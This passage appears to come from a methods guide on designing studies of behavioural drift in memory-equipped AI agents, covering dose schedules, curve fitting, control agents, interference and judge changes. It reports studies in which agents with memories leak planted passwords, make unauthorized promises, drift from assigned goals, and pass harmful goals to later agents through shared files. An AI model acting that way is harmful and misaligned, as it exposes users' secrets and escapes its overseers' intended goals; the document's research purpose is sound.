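The timing of these events depends on the agent's behaviour. Software usually summarises at a set length, so an agent that reads and writes more reaches that length sooner, and a difference between before and after may partly reflect wordiness. Researchers can avoid this by forcing the summarisation at a randomly chosen task number. A new user is harder to handle because the work changes too, so it is essential to use identical probes before and after. Any such study estimates the effect of the event, not that of the months of experience around it.

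### Measuring at set doses

A third approach treats experience as a dose instead of choosing a single onset. Researchers give the probes at set amounts of experience, as Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) did every 200 interactions in *Remembering More, Risking More*. The measurement at zero dose serves as the "before".

Researchers could measure the dose in tasks, stored notes or tokens (the word fragments that models read). Memory size is closer to the suspected cause, but it depends partly on the agent's behavior. If careless agents write fewer notes, comparing large and small memories will partly compare careful agents with careless ones. The number of tasks is a safer measure because the researcher assigns it. Reporting memory size alongside it takes little extra work.

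A dose design still needs control agents. *MemGuard* (2026), a test of memory systems, let one memory grow over a long sequence of tasks and reported results at five points. The efficiency of an agent without memory also varied along the sequence, mainly because some tasks were harder than others. *MemGuard* reports averages over all tasks up to each point. A drift study needs a separate score for each dose, because a cumulative average would show a steady fall of 10 points as a fall of 5 at the last checkpoint.

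### Fitting a curve to the differences

Researchers who have scores at many doses can study the shape of the drift. *Progressive-Change BACIPS* (Thiault and colleagues, 2017) extends the BACI paired series (BACIPS) to do this. The researcher fits several curves to the later differences between exposed and control scores and compares the fits, instead of averaging those differences. The team tested four curves and notes on the Methods Blog that others are possible.

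In one common notation, $x$ is the dose, $B$ is the average difference before exposure, $M$ is the eventual change and $S$ is the change per task. Half of the eventual change has happened by dose $L$, and $K$ sets how abruptly the change happens. The table shows four invented agents that have all lost 10 points by task 1,000.

| Shape | Difference at dose $x$ | Change by task 250 | By 500 | By 750 | By 1,000 | Average change |
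|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | $B + M$ | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Linear | $B + Sx$ | −2.5 | −5 | −7.5 | −10 | −5 |
| Asymptotic | $B + \frac{Mx}{L + x}$ | −7.9 | −9.2 | −9.7 | −10 | −8.4 |
| Sigmoid | $B + \frac{Mx^K}{L^K + x^K}$ | −0.2 | −5.1 | −9.3 | −10 | −4.9 |

A step suggests a single cause, such as one bad note or one lost rule, and deleting the note or restoring the rule may be enough to fix it. A linear fall suggests that every task does a little harm, with no sign of levelling off. In an asymptotic fall, early experience causes most of the damage. That could happen if the software retrieves only a few notes per task, so that new notes eventually replace old ones instead of adding to them. The sigmoid is the most worrying for a firm that tests its agents briefly before using them. The agent with the sigmoid decline seems fine at task 250 but has suffered half the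 damage by task 500. Drift might follow this curve if a habit takes hold only once the memory contains enough similar precedents.

The simulation in *Agent Drift* assumes a similar pattern. Its stability score falls by 0.08 per 50 interactions over the first 100, and by 0.19 per 50 between interactions 300 and 400. This accelerating fall could be the first half of a sigmoid, or it could continue without levelling off. Only later measurements could show which.

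A more flexible curve nearly always passes closer to the data, so a fair comparison has to penalise flexibility. A widely used score is the corrected Akaike information criterion, where lower is better:

$$\text{AICc} = n\ln\frac{\text{RSS}}{n} + 2k + \frac{2k(k+1)}{n-k-1}$$

Here $n$ is the number of occasions, RSS is the sum of the squared distances between the measurements and the curve, and $k$ is the number of quantities the researcher estimates, including the amount of noise. The value of $k$ is 3 for a step or a line, 4 for the asymptotic curve and 5 for the sigmoid.

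For the purchasing agents, the monthly differences were +2, +1 and +3 before memory was turned on and −3, −5 and −4 afterwards. A step model has an RSS of 4, while a line that starts to fall when memory is turned on has an RSS of about 13. Both models have the same number of parameters, $k$, so the step is preferred. But with only one measurement a month, an asymptotic fall that levelled off within three weeks would look just like a step. Only extra measurements soon after the onset could distinguish the two.

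The last term of the formula becomes very large when there are few occasions. The next table shows how many times larger the line's RSS must be than the curve's for the curve to have the lower AICc.

| Occasions before + after | Asymptotic | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 3 + 4 | 7.4 | About 3,000 |
| 4 + 8 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 + 14 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

With four occasions after the onset, a study has practically no chance of identifying a sigmoid. With eight, the chance depends on the noise. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1 point, as the purchasing agents' did, a line fitted to the sigmoid agent above has on average about 3.3 times the sigmoid's RSS, which is enough to identify the sigmoid. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the ratio is only about 1.8, and the line would usually be selected. Eight occasions after the onset therefore seems a sensible minimum, and noisy probes may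 need fourteen or more. In simulations by Thiault and colleagues, their method picked the right curve under most conditions, but it also preferred one that was too simple when the data were sparse and the true response was complex. If a short study selects a line, that is therefore only weak evidence that drift is linear.

Some statisticians object to choosing the curve from the data. The tutorial *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* advises researchers to settle the expected shape in advance, because choosing it from the outcome makes it easier to mistake chance for an effect. Where too little is known, it suggests exploring other data first. Getting other data is hard with hospitals but fairly easy with agents, since researchers can choose the curve on one batch and estimate its size on a fresh batch.

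### Level and trend

Progressive-Change BACIPS assumes that the difference between the groups was steady before exposure. Wauchope and colleagues drop that assumption and estimate two changes separately, an immediate change in level and a change in trend. Applied to paired differences, their model becomes

$$D_t = \alpha + \beta t + \gamma A_t + \delta A_t t$$

where $t$ counts occasions from the first one after exposure begins, and $A_t$ is 0 before exposure and 1 afterwards. The jump in level is $\gamma$, and $\delta$ is the change in slope. The earlier slope, $\beta$, should be near zero if the two groups were moving in parallel.

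Their example is an elephant population that was shrinking until a hunting ban and then began to recover. The average count can still be lower after the ban than before, so comparing averages could make a successful ban look harmful. They also analysed counts of a sea duck, the common merganser, at a site that gained protection in 1997 and at a similar unprotected site. Neither the averages (p = 0.38) nor the immediate change showed a clear effect, but the trend had clearly improved at the protected site (p = 0.01). The check for parallel trends passed only narrowly (p = 0.09), so this result is less certain than its p-value suggests.

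Memory could plausibly push level and trend in opposite directions. Suppose an agent's first notes remind it of the approval rule and raise its score by 6 points at once, after which it loses a point every 100 tasks. Over 1,000 tasks the average change is +1, so the firm concludes that memory is harmless, although the agent is by then 4 points below where it started. Fitting the model would show both the level change, $\gamma$ = +6, and the trend change, $\delta$ = −1 per 100 tasks.

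Trends can also mislead. Wauchope and colleagues point out that when a population dies out, its trend changes from declining to flat, which appears as an improvement in a trend model. The same would be true of an agent whose compliance fell to zero and stayed there.

### Staggering the starts

If all the exposed agents start accumulating memory on the same day, data from those agents alone can't separate the effects of tenure from those of calendar date. Comparing them with control agents can, as long as both groups respond to outside events in the same way. Staggering the start dates provides a second check, because agents with different tenures can be compared on the same date.

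*Quasi-Experimental Designs* describes how fisheries scientists faced this problem with hatcheries in British Columbia. Hatchery-raised coho salmon survived well when the hatcheries opened in the 1970s but very poorly ten years later. Disease might have built up in the hatcheries, or the ocean might have changed over the same decade. In 1988 Walters, Collie and Webb proposed a staircase design for such cases. Researchers would monitor several streams from the outset, open a hatchery on a different one each year, and leave one stream without a hatchery.

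Psychologists use the same idea for skills that a person can't simply unlearn. *Improving Use of Social Communicative Gestures by Children with Autism* explains that in a multiple-baseline design, participants start the treatment at different times and nobody has to stop it. In the medical version, called a stepped-wedge trial, sites start in random order.

In the schedule below, four groups of identical agents work at the same pace. Researchers clear each group's memory after every task until that group's exposure starts. Each cell shows the percentage of probes on which the agents ask for approval, with the number of tasks in memory in brackets. The scores are invented and fall by 2 points for every 100 tasks in memory. A provider's update between tasks 200 and 300 lowers every group's score by another 4 points.

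| Group | Task 0 | Task 100 | Task 200 | Task 300 | Task 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, starts at 0 | 90 (0) | 88 (100) | 86 (200) | 80 (300) | 78 (400) |
| B, starts at 100 | 90 (0) | 90 (0) | 88 (100) | 82 (200) | 80 (300) |
| C, starts at 200 | 90 (0) | 90 (0) | 90 (0) | 84 (100) | 82 (200) |
| D, starts at 300 | 90 (0) | 90 (0) | 90 (0) | 86 (0) | 84 (100) |

Group A alone would be puzzling. It loses 2 points, then 2, then 6, as if its drift had suddenly sped up. Reading down the column for task 300 removes the date from the comparison, and each extra 100 tasks in memory costs 2 points, just as it did earlier. Comparing the groups when each has 100 tasks in memory removes tenure instead. Groups A and B score 88 at that stage, and C and D score 84, so something lowered every group's score between tasks 200 and 300. (All four groups run the same model version; if versions differed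 as well, separating the influences would be harder, as a later section explains.)

In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026), an effect that was strong in eight runs in May 2026 was absent from eight identical runs in June. A silent update to GPT-4o seemed the only plausible explanation.

The groups should run at the same time. Psychologists sometimes study participants one after another, and Slocum, Pinkelman and colleagues (2022), in *Threats to Internal Validity in Multiple-Baseline Design Variations*, question the common view that this is less rigorous. Their argument matters when participants are hard to recruit, but agents are easy to run concurrently, so there is little reason to give up comparing the groups at each point in time.

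*Factors affecting power in stepped wedge trials* warns that researchers using staggered designs have usually assumed an immediate, constant effect, and that this can give severely misleading results when the effect grows with exposure. Applied to the schedule, a standard model with one number for each group, one for each occasion and one for having any memory estimates the effect of memory as −1 point. The true effect is between −2 and −8 in every exposed cell, and averages −4. The estimate is too small because the model uses agents that are still drifting as controls. Between tasks 300 and 400, group D gains its first memories and loses 2 points, but the other groups also lose 2 points, so D appears unaffected. Estimating a separate effect for each tenure avoids this error, and a fifth group that never accumulates memory would provide an unexposed control throughout.

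The effect of a given amount of memory may also change with the date. Lee, Turner and Kenny (2025) say in *Analysis of Stepped‐Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials When Treatment Effects Vary* that this possibility has received less study. An updated model might rely more on its notes than the old one. In the schedule, groups that differ by 100 tasks in memory are 2 points apart both before and after the update. If that gap had widened to 3 points from task 300 onwards, the update would have increased the effect of memory as well as lowering everyone's score.

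## Choosing the control agents

The purchasing agents' contrast of −6 points came from comparing them with agents that worked on the same dates without a memory. With different control agents, the same 11-point fall could have given a contrast of −3 or −11, even if every measurement was correct.

### Near enough and far enough

Stewart-Oaten and colleagues advise ecologists to place a control site near enough to the affected site to share its weather and other natural events, but far enough away to be largely beyond the influence of the discharge. The two sites need not be alike, as long as they change in parallel and large, long-lasting disturbances affect both about equally. Disturbances could be unequal if the control site is close to the mouth of a creek, where heavy runoff might affect it for several surveys in a row. Researchers can then measure the creek's flow and adjust for it.

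*Planning and Standard Operating Procedures for the Use of Rotenone*, a manual for fisheries managers who use a fish poison, requires control sites to match the habitat of the treated water and have similar weather and flow. Managers sometimes add a second chemical to neutralise the poison, and the manual counts the water they treat this way as a separate impact area. Similarly, an agent whose memory someone has filtered or tidied makes a poor control because it has had a treatment of its own.

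In a river study, a more distant control site receives less of the pollution, but its weather is also less like the affected site's. Studies of agents largely avoid this trade-off, because two agents can run on the same model and receive the same tasks on the same day without any contact with each other. The ideal control agent shares the exposed agent's model, task stream, dates and probes, and differs only in the exposure. Varying only the exposure can be hard when the exposure is a memory, because an agent with a memory has a longer input as well as a set of notes.

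### Four candidates

Suppose the firm ran four kinds of control alongside the exposed purchasing agents, whose approval rate fell by 11 points. The changes are invented.

| Control agent | What it shares with the exposed agents | Its change | Contrast | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | Model, tasks, dates | −5 | −6 | Does keeping a memory change behaviour? |
| Neutral memory of similar size | Model, tasks, dates, amount of stored text | −6 | −5 | Do the contents of the memory matter? |
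| Copy given different tasks | Model, dates, memory system | −8 | −3 | Does this work cause more drift than other work? |
| Another provider's model, no memory | Tasks, dates | 0 | −11 | Did these two agents change by different amounts? |

For most studies, the agent without memory is the best first choice of control, because comparing against it helps show whether a firm should let its agents keep memories. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes a language model that repeatedly consolidated its own notes. The notes helped at first, but as the model kept rewriting them, its performance fell below that of an agent with no memory. Researchers could not have found the point where this happened by comparing two agents with memories.

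But removing the memory also shortens the model's input. Renor (2026), in *One Run Is Not Enough*, ran a small coding agent on 98 tasks with and without an automatic reminder of its latest finding. The reminder made no measurable difference to success, but it took up room in the input, and on one of the three computing services the agents with reminders had to summarise their records more often. Chen found that summaries can lose rules. If the only control is an agent with no memory, researchers could therefore mistake damage caused by the memory's length for damage caused by its contents.

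Comparing an agent with a copy given different tasks measures only the drift that depends on the tasks. Both copies accumulate memories, so any drift that all experience causes cancels out, and a contrast of zero could mean that both drifted badly. The comparison works best when both copies get the same probes after their different histories. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) builds its shopping test this way, pairing episodes that have identical later requests and differ only in the earlier history that the agent needs to remember.

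An agent running on another model is usually a poor guide to how the exposed agent would have behaved without the exposure. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) tested six models on election questions with and without a memory that the user distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about election integrity. Claude Opus 5.5 cited an article containing misinformation or a conspiracy theory in 54% of its answers with the memory, up from 24% without it. Three OpenAI models never cited such an article in either condition. Another provider's model is still useful as an extra control. If agents from two providers change in the same week, the cause is more likely to be something they share, such as a tool or the tasks, than an update to one model.

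### Neutral memories

A neutral memory plays the part of a placebo. In MEMDRIFT, the benchmark that Dabas and colleagues built to test slanted memories, each slanted set of five or six memories has a neutral partner with the same structure, format, length and level of detail. The neutral memories describe ordinary personal life and have no bearing on the task. The measure of drift is the share of settings that got worse with slanted memories, minus the share that got worse with neutral ones:

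$$\Delta = r_{\text{biased}} - r_{\text{neutral}}$$

With biased rates of 0.38 to 0.83 and neutral rates of 0.05 to 0.12, $\Delta$ ranged from 0.33 to 0.78. The neutral condition was needed to rule out the possibility that any personal notes in the input would distract a model that much. The neutral rate probably overstates the effect of having notes, because a model that varies from run to run will sometimes pick a worse setting by chance.

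People checked the neutral memories for hidden slant, which matters because even one careless note among them could spoil the control. When Dabas and colleagues varied the share of slanted memories in a set, a small share produced nearly the full effect.

Hagar used a single placebo sentence, which said that the user keeps a houseplant on their desk. All the models saw the same ten search results for a given question, and each run began in a fresh workspace. Averaged across the six models, the placebo had no detectable effect on the sources they cited. For coding agents, the placebo in *VibeMemBench* (2026) is a fixed passage of everyday sentences with no software content, inserted in the same way as the real memories.

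The choice of baseline can change a study's conclusion even when a placebo appears to do nothing. A memory that identified Hagar's user as a Democrat moved citations 0.035 to the left, on a scale from −1 to +1, compared with no memory. The 95% interval ran from −0.072 to 0.002, so the shift could have been chance. Compared with the houseplant memory, the shift was 0.05 and the interval excluded zero. The difference between the two estimates is too small to read much into, but a researcher who chose the baseline afterwards could report either conclusion. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) had a similar problem on web tasks. Agents that had been through a persuasive exchange worked for longer than one baseline group but looked much like the other. Researchers should name the main control before they see the results.

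Extra text can also do harm. Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested this on OpenClaw and SecLaw, two platforms for agents that work inside a user's computer. They planted unique strings as passwords and gave the agents 20 routine developer tasks, each with a stored note from the agent's own earlier work that could lead it to expose a password. They then added 0, 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless developer notes. Adding more of these notes increased the rate of password exposure in all seven combinations of model and platform. With GPT-5.4, the rate levelled off at 0.10 on OpenClaw but reached 0.30 on SecLaw.

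A control with the same quantity of notes would have removed this effect from the comparison, although a firm would want to know about it. Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that a long memory may draw the model's attention away from its safety instructions, or that constant talk of settings and services may make handling passwords seem routine. Only the first explanation is an effect of length alone. Adding a group with 20,000 tokens of notes about houseplants could help distinguish the two explanations.

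Researchers can split the total effect of memory by using both a no-memory control and a control with neutral notes. In the table, memory lowered the purchasing agents' results by 6 points, of which 1 came from having any notes and 5 from what the notes contained.

### The Enron mailbox

Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested an email assistant on 1,867 emails from a real mailbox at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The emails date from January 2000 to August 2001. Another language model judged whether each reply broke a rule, for example by leaking private information or making an unauthorized promise. The running total of violations rose over the 20 months, which looks like drift.

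The running total also climbed for an assistant with no memory, which could not have drifted through experience. A running total can never fall, so we can learn little from the curve's direction alone. The emails had also changed as Enron approached collapse. More of them arrived and their subjects became more sensitive, so there were more chances to say something harmful.

The assistant with memory broke more rules than the one without. Subtracting one curve from the other would remove the violations that the emails alone caused, but the gap could still widen without any change in the assistant's tendency to break rules. For example, a stored secret does far more damage when the next email is from a creditor asking about the company's finances than when it is about lunch. The team therefore needed to keep the questions constant as well as include a control.

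Their solution has four steps:

1. Start with an empty memory and replay the first 200 interactions, then save the memory.
2. Put 40 fixed probes to the assistant with that memory in read-only mode, so that the probes leave no trace in it.
3. Put the same probes to the same model with no memory.
4. Repeat for the first 400 interactions, the first 600 and so on.

The assistant's memory is read-only during the probes so that the measurement doesn't add to its experience. Comparing its results with those of the matched no-memory run excludes violations that the probe would provoke even without memory.

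The researchers did this with eight memory designs, on the Enron emails and on two invented streams of about 4,000 interactions each. One stream came from a medical practice and the other from a university registrar's office. On the invented streams, the results depended heavily on how the memory worked:

| Memory design | What it retrieves | Memory-induced violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term | The most recent entries, word for word | Flat, often 0.1 to 0.2 |
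| Long-term | The entries most similar to the request, however old | Rises to roughly 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Generative Agents | Entries ranked by recency, importance and similarity | Rises to roughly 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Self-Controlled Memory | Similar entries, often as summaries | Rises to roughly 0.3 to 0.5 |
| MemTree | Entries and summaries arranged in a tree | Rises to roughly 0.3 to 0.5 |

On Enron, the rates were lower, at about 0.05 to 0.15, but the trend and the ranking of the designs were similar. Al-Tawaha and colleagues attribute the steeper rises to summaries and to broad searches of old material. In one example, the memory combined two employees' severance payments, of £15,000 and £25,000, into a range for European staff, and the assistant then promised a third employee £20,000. The evidence for broad search seems stronger, because long-term memory retrieves no summaries yet was among the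 designs with the larger increases.

The rise might have come from the order of the interactions instead of their content. To test this, the team kept the memory's length and the probes fixed and changed only the order. Shuffling blocks of 50 interactions largely preserved the upward trend. Shuffling every interaction individually also preserved it in several designs, but MemTree's rate dropped substantially, perhaps because its tree depends on which entries arrive near each other. The team concluded that content is the main cause and order a secondary one.

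Two agents with the same experiences in a different order may not be interchangeable as controls. *RoutePrism* (2026) studied construction order and found that memories built by different routes led to different answers on 63 selected questions, even after the researchers matched the length of the prompts.

Changing only the order of the emails in memory also leaves the amount of content confounded with its type. Enron's later emails were more sensitive, so memories became more sensitive as they grew longer. Filling memories of each length with emails drawn at random from the whole mailbox would separate the effects of length and sensitivity.

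### Excluded pairs and selected probes

The published rate is not a plain subtraction. A probe counts as a memory-induced violation only if the reply with memory breaks a rule, the matched reply without memory doesn't, and the harmful content matches something the assistant retrieved. Al-Tawaha and colleagues exclude cases in which both replies break a rule. (An appendix calls the run without memory an optional check, although the main text makes it part of the definition.)

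Suppose that, out of 100 probes, both replies break a rule on 10, only the reply with memory does on 20, only the reply without memory does on 8, and neither does on 62. The violation rate is 30% with memory and 18% without, a difference of 12 percentage points. Counting only the probes where the reply with memory breaks a rule and the other doesn't gives 20, which ignores the 8 probes on which memory may have prevented a violation, perhaps by supplying the relevant rule.

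Chance also produces one-sided cases. If memory had no effect and every reply had an independent 10% chance of breaking a rule, about 9 in 100 probes would still show a violation only with memory. Requiring the content to be traceable to memory should remove many of these, but it can't restore the cases where memory helped.

The exclusion also makes the rate depend on how the model behaves without memory. If an update made the model break rules on half the probes without memory, those probes could no longer count, and the memory-induced rate might fall even though the assistant had become more dangerous. The rate would also miss any case where both replies leak something but the one with memory leaks far more. Reporting all four numbers would avoid these problems without extra work.

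The choice of probes can also affect the results. One of the two probe sets contained only ordinary requests on which at least one memory design had broken a rule in a pilot run. This makes effects easier to see, but the resulting rates don't measure how often an office would meet such failures, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. Including probes because the leakiest design failed on them also tends to exaggerate its distance from the others. If the pilot used long memories, the set would also favour probes on which agents fail when their memory is long, which could create part of the upward trend. The second set, drawn at random, showed the same trend at lower rates, so selection is unlikely to explain all of it. A new study could use one batch of copies to choose its probes and another to take the measurements.

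Al-Tawaha and colleagues also compared the judge's verdicts with a human reader's on 855 pairs of replies and found that it flagged too many replies, so the published rates are upper limits. The judge wrongly flagged 35 of 772 safe replies written without memory (4.5%) and 112 of 678 written with it (16.5%). The researchers argue that such errors raise the rate equally at every memory length, but if false alarms also become more common as the memory grows, they could account for part of the rise. This is less of a concern for the Enron result, because only 2 of the false alarms came from that mailbox.

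### Assigning copies at random

Stewart-Oaten and colleagues explained a site's average level by imagining going back in time and running the same stretch of sea again under the same conditions. Chance events would differ on each run, and the average over many runs would be the quantity of interest. Researchers can come close to doing this with an agent by saving a snapshot, making 20 copies and picking 10 at random to keep accumulating memories. The other 10 are the controls, and they go back to the snapshot's memory after every task. Comparing the two groups measures the effect of further experience on that agent, whatever it had already learned.

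Ecologists can rarely assign sites to treatments at random, and the Applied Ecologists blog's *Study design matters in ecology* (2019) points out that doing so can be impossible. Stewart-Oaten and colleagues thought this mattered less when the question concerned one power station, because the study then doesn't need a representative sample of places. A firm that cares about one long-serving assistant can make the same argument, but it can also randomise.

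A good copy of an agent includes more than its memory file. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) describes common coding agents that researchers can duplicate only by stopping and restarting them, which loses the contents of their programs' working memory. Its method clones a running environment, including its processes, files and network state. *Planarian* (2026) also records the state of outside services the agent has changed, even if those services offer no way to save it.

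Copies of one snapshot have no true difference at the start, so any gap in their baseline scores comes from chance or a copying error. The baseline is therefore no longer needed to remove bias, and subtracting it can increase random error. Suppose each group's average has a random error of 2 points on each occasion. If the errors are independent, comparing the groups only after the exposure gives an error of $\sqrt{2^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.8$ points, while the BACI contrast, which uses four averages, gives an error of $\sqrt{4 \times 2^2} = 4$ points. This is consistent with Christie and colleagues' randomised datasets, in which full subtraction did slightly worse.

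Baseline measurements are still worth taking. If one copy scores far below the others before the exposure starts, it may be missing a file or a setting. Baselines can also improve precision when the copies come from several agents, such as one from each department. The copies' scores then differ for lasting reasons, and covariance adjustment can remove some of that variation. Putting copies of each department's agent in both groups has much the same effect.

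Identical copies won't behave identically. When Renor ran the same task twice, the outcome changed about one time in five, so a difference between two copies on a few tasks proves very little. Random assignment allows a simple test. If memory makes no difference, the labels "exposed" and "control" are interchangeable within each matched pair. With six pairs, chance alone would make the exposed copy do worse in all six in one study out of 64. Hagar used this kind of test on matched runs with and without memory, swapping the labels at random 100,000 times to see how often chance gave a difference as large as the observed one. Hagar's software can also randomize the order of the runs, so that a change by the provider is unlikely to fall mainly on one group.

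### Live users and a changing web

Researchers can copy an agent but not the people it works for. Suppose two copies of the office assistant receive the same complaint from a customer. One apologises and the other asks for a receipt. The customer can respond to only one of them, and after that the copies can't receive the same tasks unless one of them reads replies to something it never wrote. The difference in their later tasks is partly a result of the exposure, so adjusting for that difference could remove some of the effect under study.

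Replaying recorded tasks, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did, keeps the task streams identical. But the recorded people never react to what the agent does, so the study misses drift that builds up through their reactions. A firm can instead assign each new customer at random to an exposed or a control copy of the agent. The copies then do different work, but the customers can respond naturally, and with enough of them the mix of customers starts out similar in both groups.

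The web causes a similar problem because a page may change between one copy's visit and the next. Hagar therefore gave the models stored search results and pages. This isolates the effect of memory but excludes any effect it might have on what an agent searches for. Actions in the outside world are even harder to control. *L3M* (2026), a system that can start a new agent from any point in another's history, can restore files but can't undo a web request already sent, so if two copies of a purchasing agent place the same order, the firm gets two deliveries.

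### When the exposure reaches the controls

Interference occurs when one unit's exposure affects another unit, as when discharge into a river drifts to the control site. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) lists routes by which harmful content can spread between agents, including messages, shared memory stores and shared files. It describes an experiment in which researchers gave agents harmful goals through their instructions, and the agents could store these goals for a later agent to pursue, even one on a different model. When the researchers switched off the memory system, some agents passed the goals on through shared files.

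An agent can leak information without anyone intending harm. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of a research group's assistant that learns one user's crystallography methods and writes them into a shared guide. When another user asks what the group is doing, the assistant answers from the guide and reveals unpublished work. An agent that had never worked for the first user could make the same mistake by reading the guide.

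Interference often makes an effect look smaller. If memory lowers the purchasing agents' approval rate by 6 points, and a shared folder passes a third of that effect to the controls, the controls' rate falls by 2 points and the measured contrast is only −4. Interference can also exaggerate an effect. If exposed agents slow down and the firm sends their easy requests to the controls, the controls may accumulate easy successes and look more reliable than they otherwise would have.

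*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) shows how strongly one agent's record can affect another. Agents in the study managed a simulated investment fund and were told to maximise profit, while stakeholder messages urged them to protect the environment. Drift was roughly the share of money in stocks that didn't serve the assigned goal. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted, but seven newer models or variants stayed at or very near zero.

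The researchers then had each newer model take over from GPT-4o-mini after step 30 and continue for 10 steps, with access to the full record of GPT-4o-mini's work. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure on their own, generally continued the drift. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognised the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently. In a longer test where the goal changed partway through, only GPT-5.1 did.

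These results don't show that every shared note will spread drift. The newer models inherited an entire record and the investments that went with it, which is much more exposure than a message or a file. The record in the first test also came from a single GPT-4o-mini run, and most models varied considerably between runs. In a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put insured patients first, only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift after the first kind of takeover. Still, the fact that a model resists pressure when it works alone is weak evidence that it will be a safe control beside agents that drift.

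The most direct remedy is to isolate the agents by giving each copy its own memory, folders and accounts, and no way to message the others. Hagar's software also ignores instruction files and add-ons on the researcher's own computer, which could otherwise affect every group. But researchers can't use isolated agents to study how drift spreads through a team, which may be the larger part of the problem in a firm where agents share notes all day.

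Alternatively, researchers can assign whole teams, so that all agents sharing a folder either accumulate memory or don't. The comparison then includes effects that spread between teammates, but the team becomes the unit of comparison, so ten teams of eight agents count as ten units, not eighty. If the budget allows, researchers can also place a few memoryless agents inside the exposed teams. The difference between their scores and those of agents in the control teams estimates how much of the exposure spreads to them.

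## Keeping the probes, the judge and the hosted model constant

Control agents protect a study only from changes that affect both groups alike. A change in how the researchers measure, called instrument change, may affect the groups differently. For example, if an ecologist counts fish with a coarse net before a factory opens and a fine net afterwards, the fine net catches small fish that used to slip through, so the count can rise even if the factory is killing fish.

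In a study of agents, the instrument is the set of probes plus the judge that scores the answers, which is often another language model. Rewording or reordering the probes, or replacing the judge, changes the instrument. The hosted model is a harder case because it is part of the agent. But if the study is meant to measure the effect of three months of memory, a provider that alters the model or its settings halfway through disturbs the comparison in much the same way.

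### When the controls cancel the change

If the ecologist also changes nets at the control site, the count there rises too. Write $u_E$ for the amount by which the new instrument shifts the exposed group's score, and $u_C$ for the shift in the control group's. Then

$$\text{measured contrast} = \text{true contrast} + (u_E - u_C)$$

The error disappears only if the two shifts are equal. Switching instruments for both groups on the same day helps, but doesn't guarantee this.

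The purchasing agents asked for approval on 92% of probes before exposure and 81% after, while their controls went from 90% to 85%. Suppose the firm replaces the judge in month four, and the new one misses one approval request in ten. The exposed agents' 81% becomes about 73%, and the controls' 85% becomes 76.5%. A before-after comparison shows a fall of 19 points instead of 11, but the contrast is −5.6 points, close to the true −6.

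Now suppose the exposed agents have picked up a terse way of asking from their notes, and the new judge misses one terse request in five. Their score drops to about 65%, and the contrast more than doubles, to about −14, even though the two groups shared a judge on each occasion.

### Reworded and reordered probes

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put 20 moral dilemmas to ten models and varied both the verb ("approve" or "oppose") and the order of the answers. With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards whichever option came last, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible bias. If researchers asked this model "Do you approve?" in March and "Do you oppose?" in June, its moral views would seem to reverse on many of the dilemmas.

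Smaller edits to a probe's wording can also change the answers. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, ran prompts repeatedly at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness. With identical prompts, 24% of GPT-4o-mini's answers were distinct. Swapping in synonyms raised the figure to 57%. This measure counts any difference in wording, so many of those answers may have meant the same thing.

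The order of the probes may have a similar effect. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, had five chatbot set-ups rate 40 presidential actions from −5 to +5, twice a day for 30 days. The actions were listed in the same order for both runs on a given day, but the order changed daily. In every set-up, ratings differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more between consecutive days than between runs on the same day. Vasilyev thinks the new order is the most likely cause, because one more day of news could hardly change the assessment of decisions made months or years earlier.

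The design can't prove Vasilyev's explanation, because the order and the date always changed together. A third daily run in a different order would have separated their effects. But if the explanation is right, reordering the list had about as much effect as waiting most of a month. Over the next 24 days, the differences grew by only 0.06 to 0.14 points, except in Mistral's chatbot, whose service changed.

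Researchers can keep one wording and one order throughout, but the result may then depend on that choice. It is safer to prepare several wordings and orders and use all of them every time.

### A new judge

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured how far scores move when only the judge changes. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash shifted the average scores of identical answers by −0.01 to +0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale. Giving the original judge a stricter scoring prompt lowered the scores of a set of summaries by 0.10 to 0.23, a drop that a firm watching a dashboard would probably have blamed on the product.

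Li checks for changes in the judge using anchors, which are old answers with fixed scores from human raters. The current judge rescores one anchor for every five new items. Since the anchors never change, a shift in the judge's scores for them must come from the judge. With 200 anchors, this method detected the new Gemini model in all 60 runs on assistant replies and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 anchors, rescored a quarter as often, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each set.

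Li also tried what the paper describes as the usual industry practice, running a significance test at the 5% level after every new observation. This raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on assistant replies in which nothing had changed, compared with 3% for Li's method, because each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm.

A drift study with a handful of occasions can store every answer and, if the judge has to change, have the new judge rescore all of them, which is simpler than what a live monitor does. Adding an average correction to the old scores would take less computation but be less reliable. Li's old and new judges gave the same score to between 26% and 84% of items, depending on the quality being scored, so an average shift hides many changes in both directions.

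### Silent changes in hosted models

Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou began this line of work in 2023 by comparing the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A provider can compress the weights, edit hidden instructions, replace a safety filter or cut the amount of reasoning without changing the model's name. In *Silent Updates* (2026), Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers and found none that lets an outsider verify that the model answering a request is the one in the provider's published safety evaluation.

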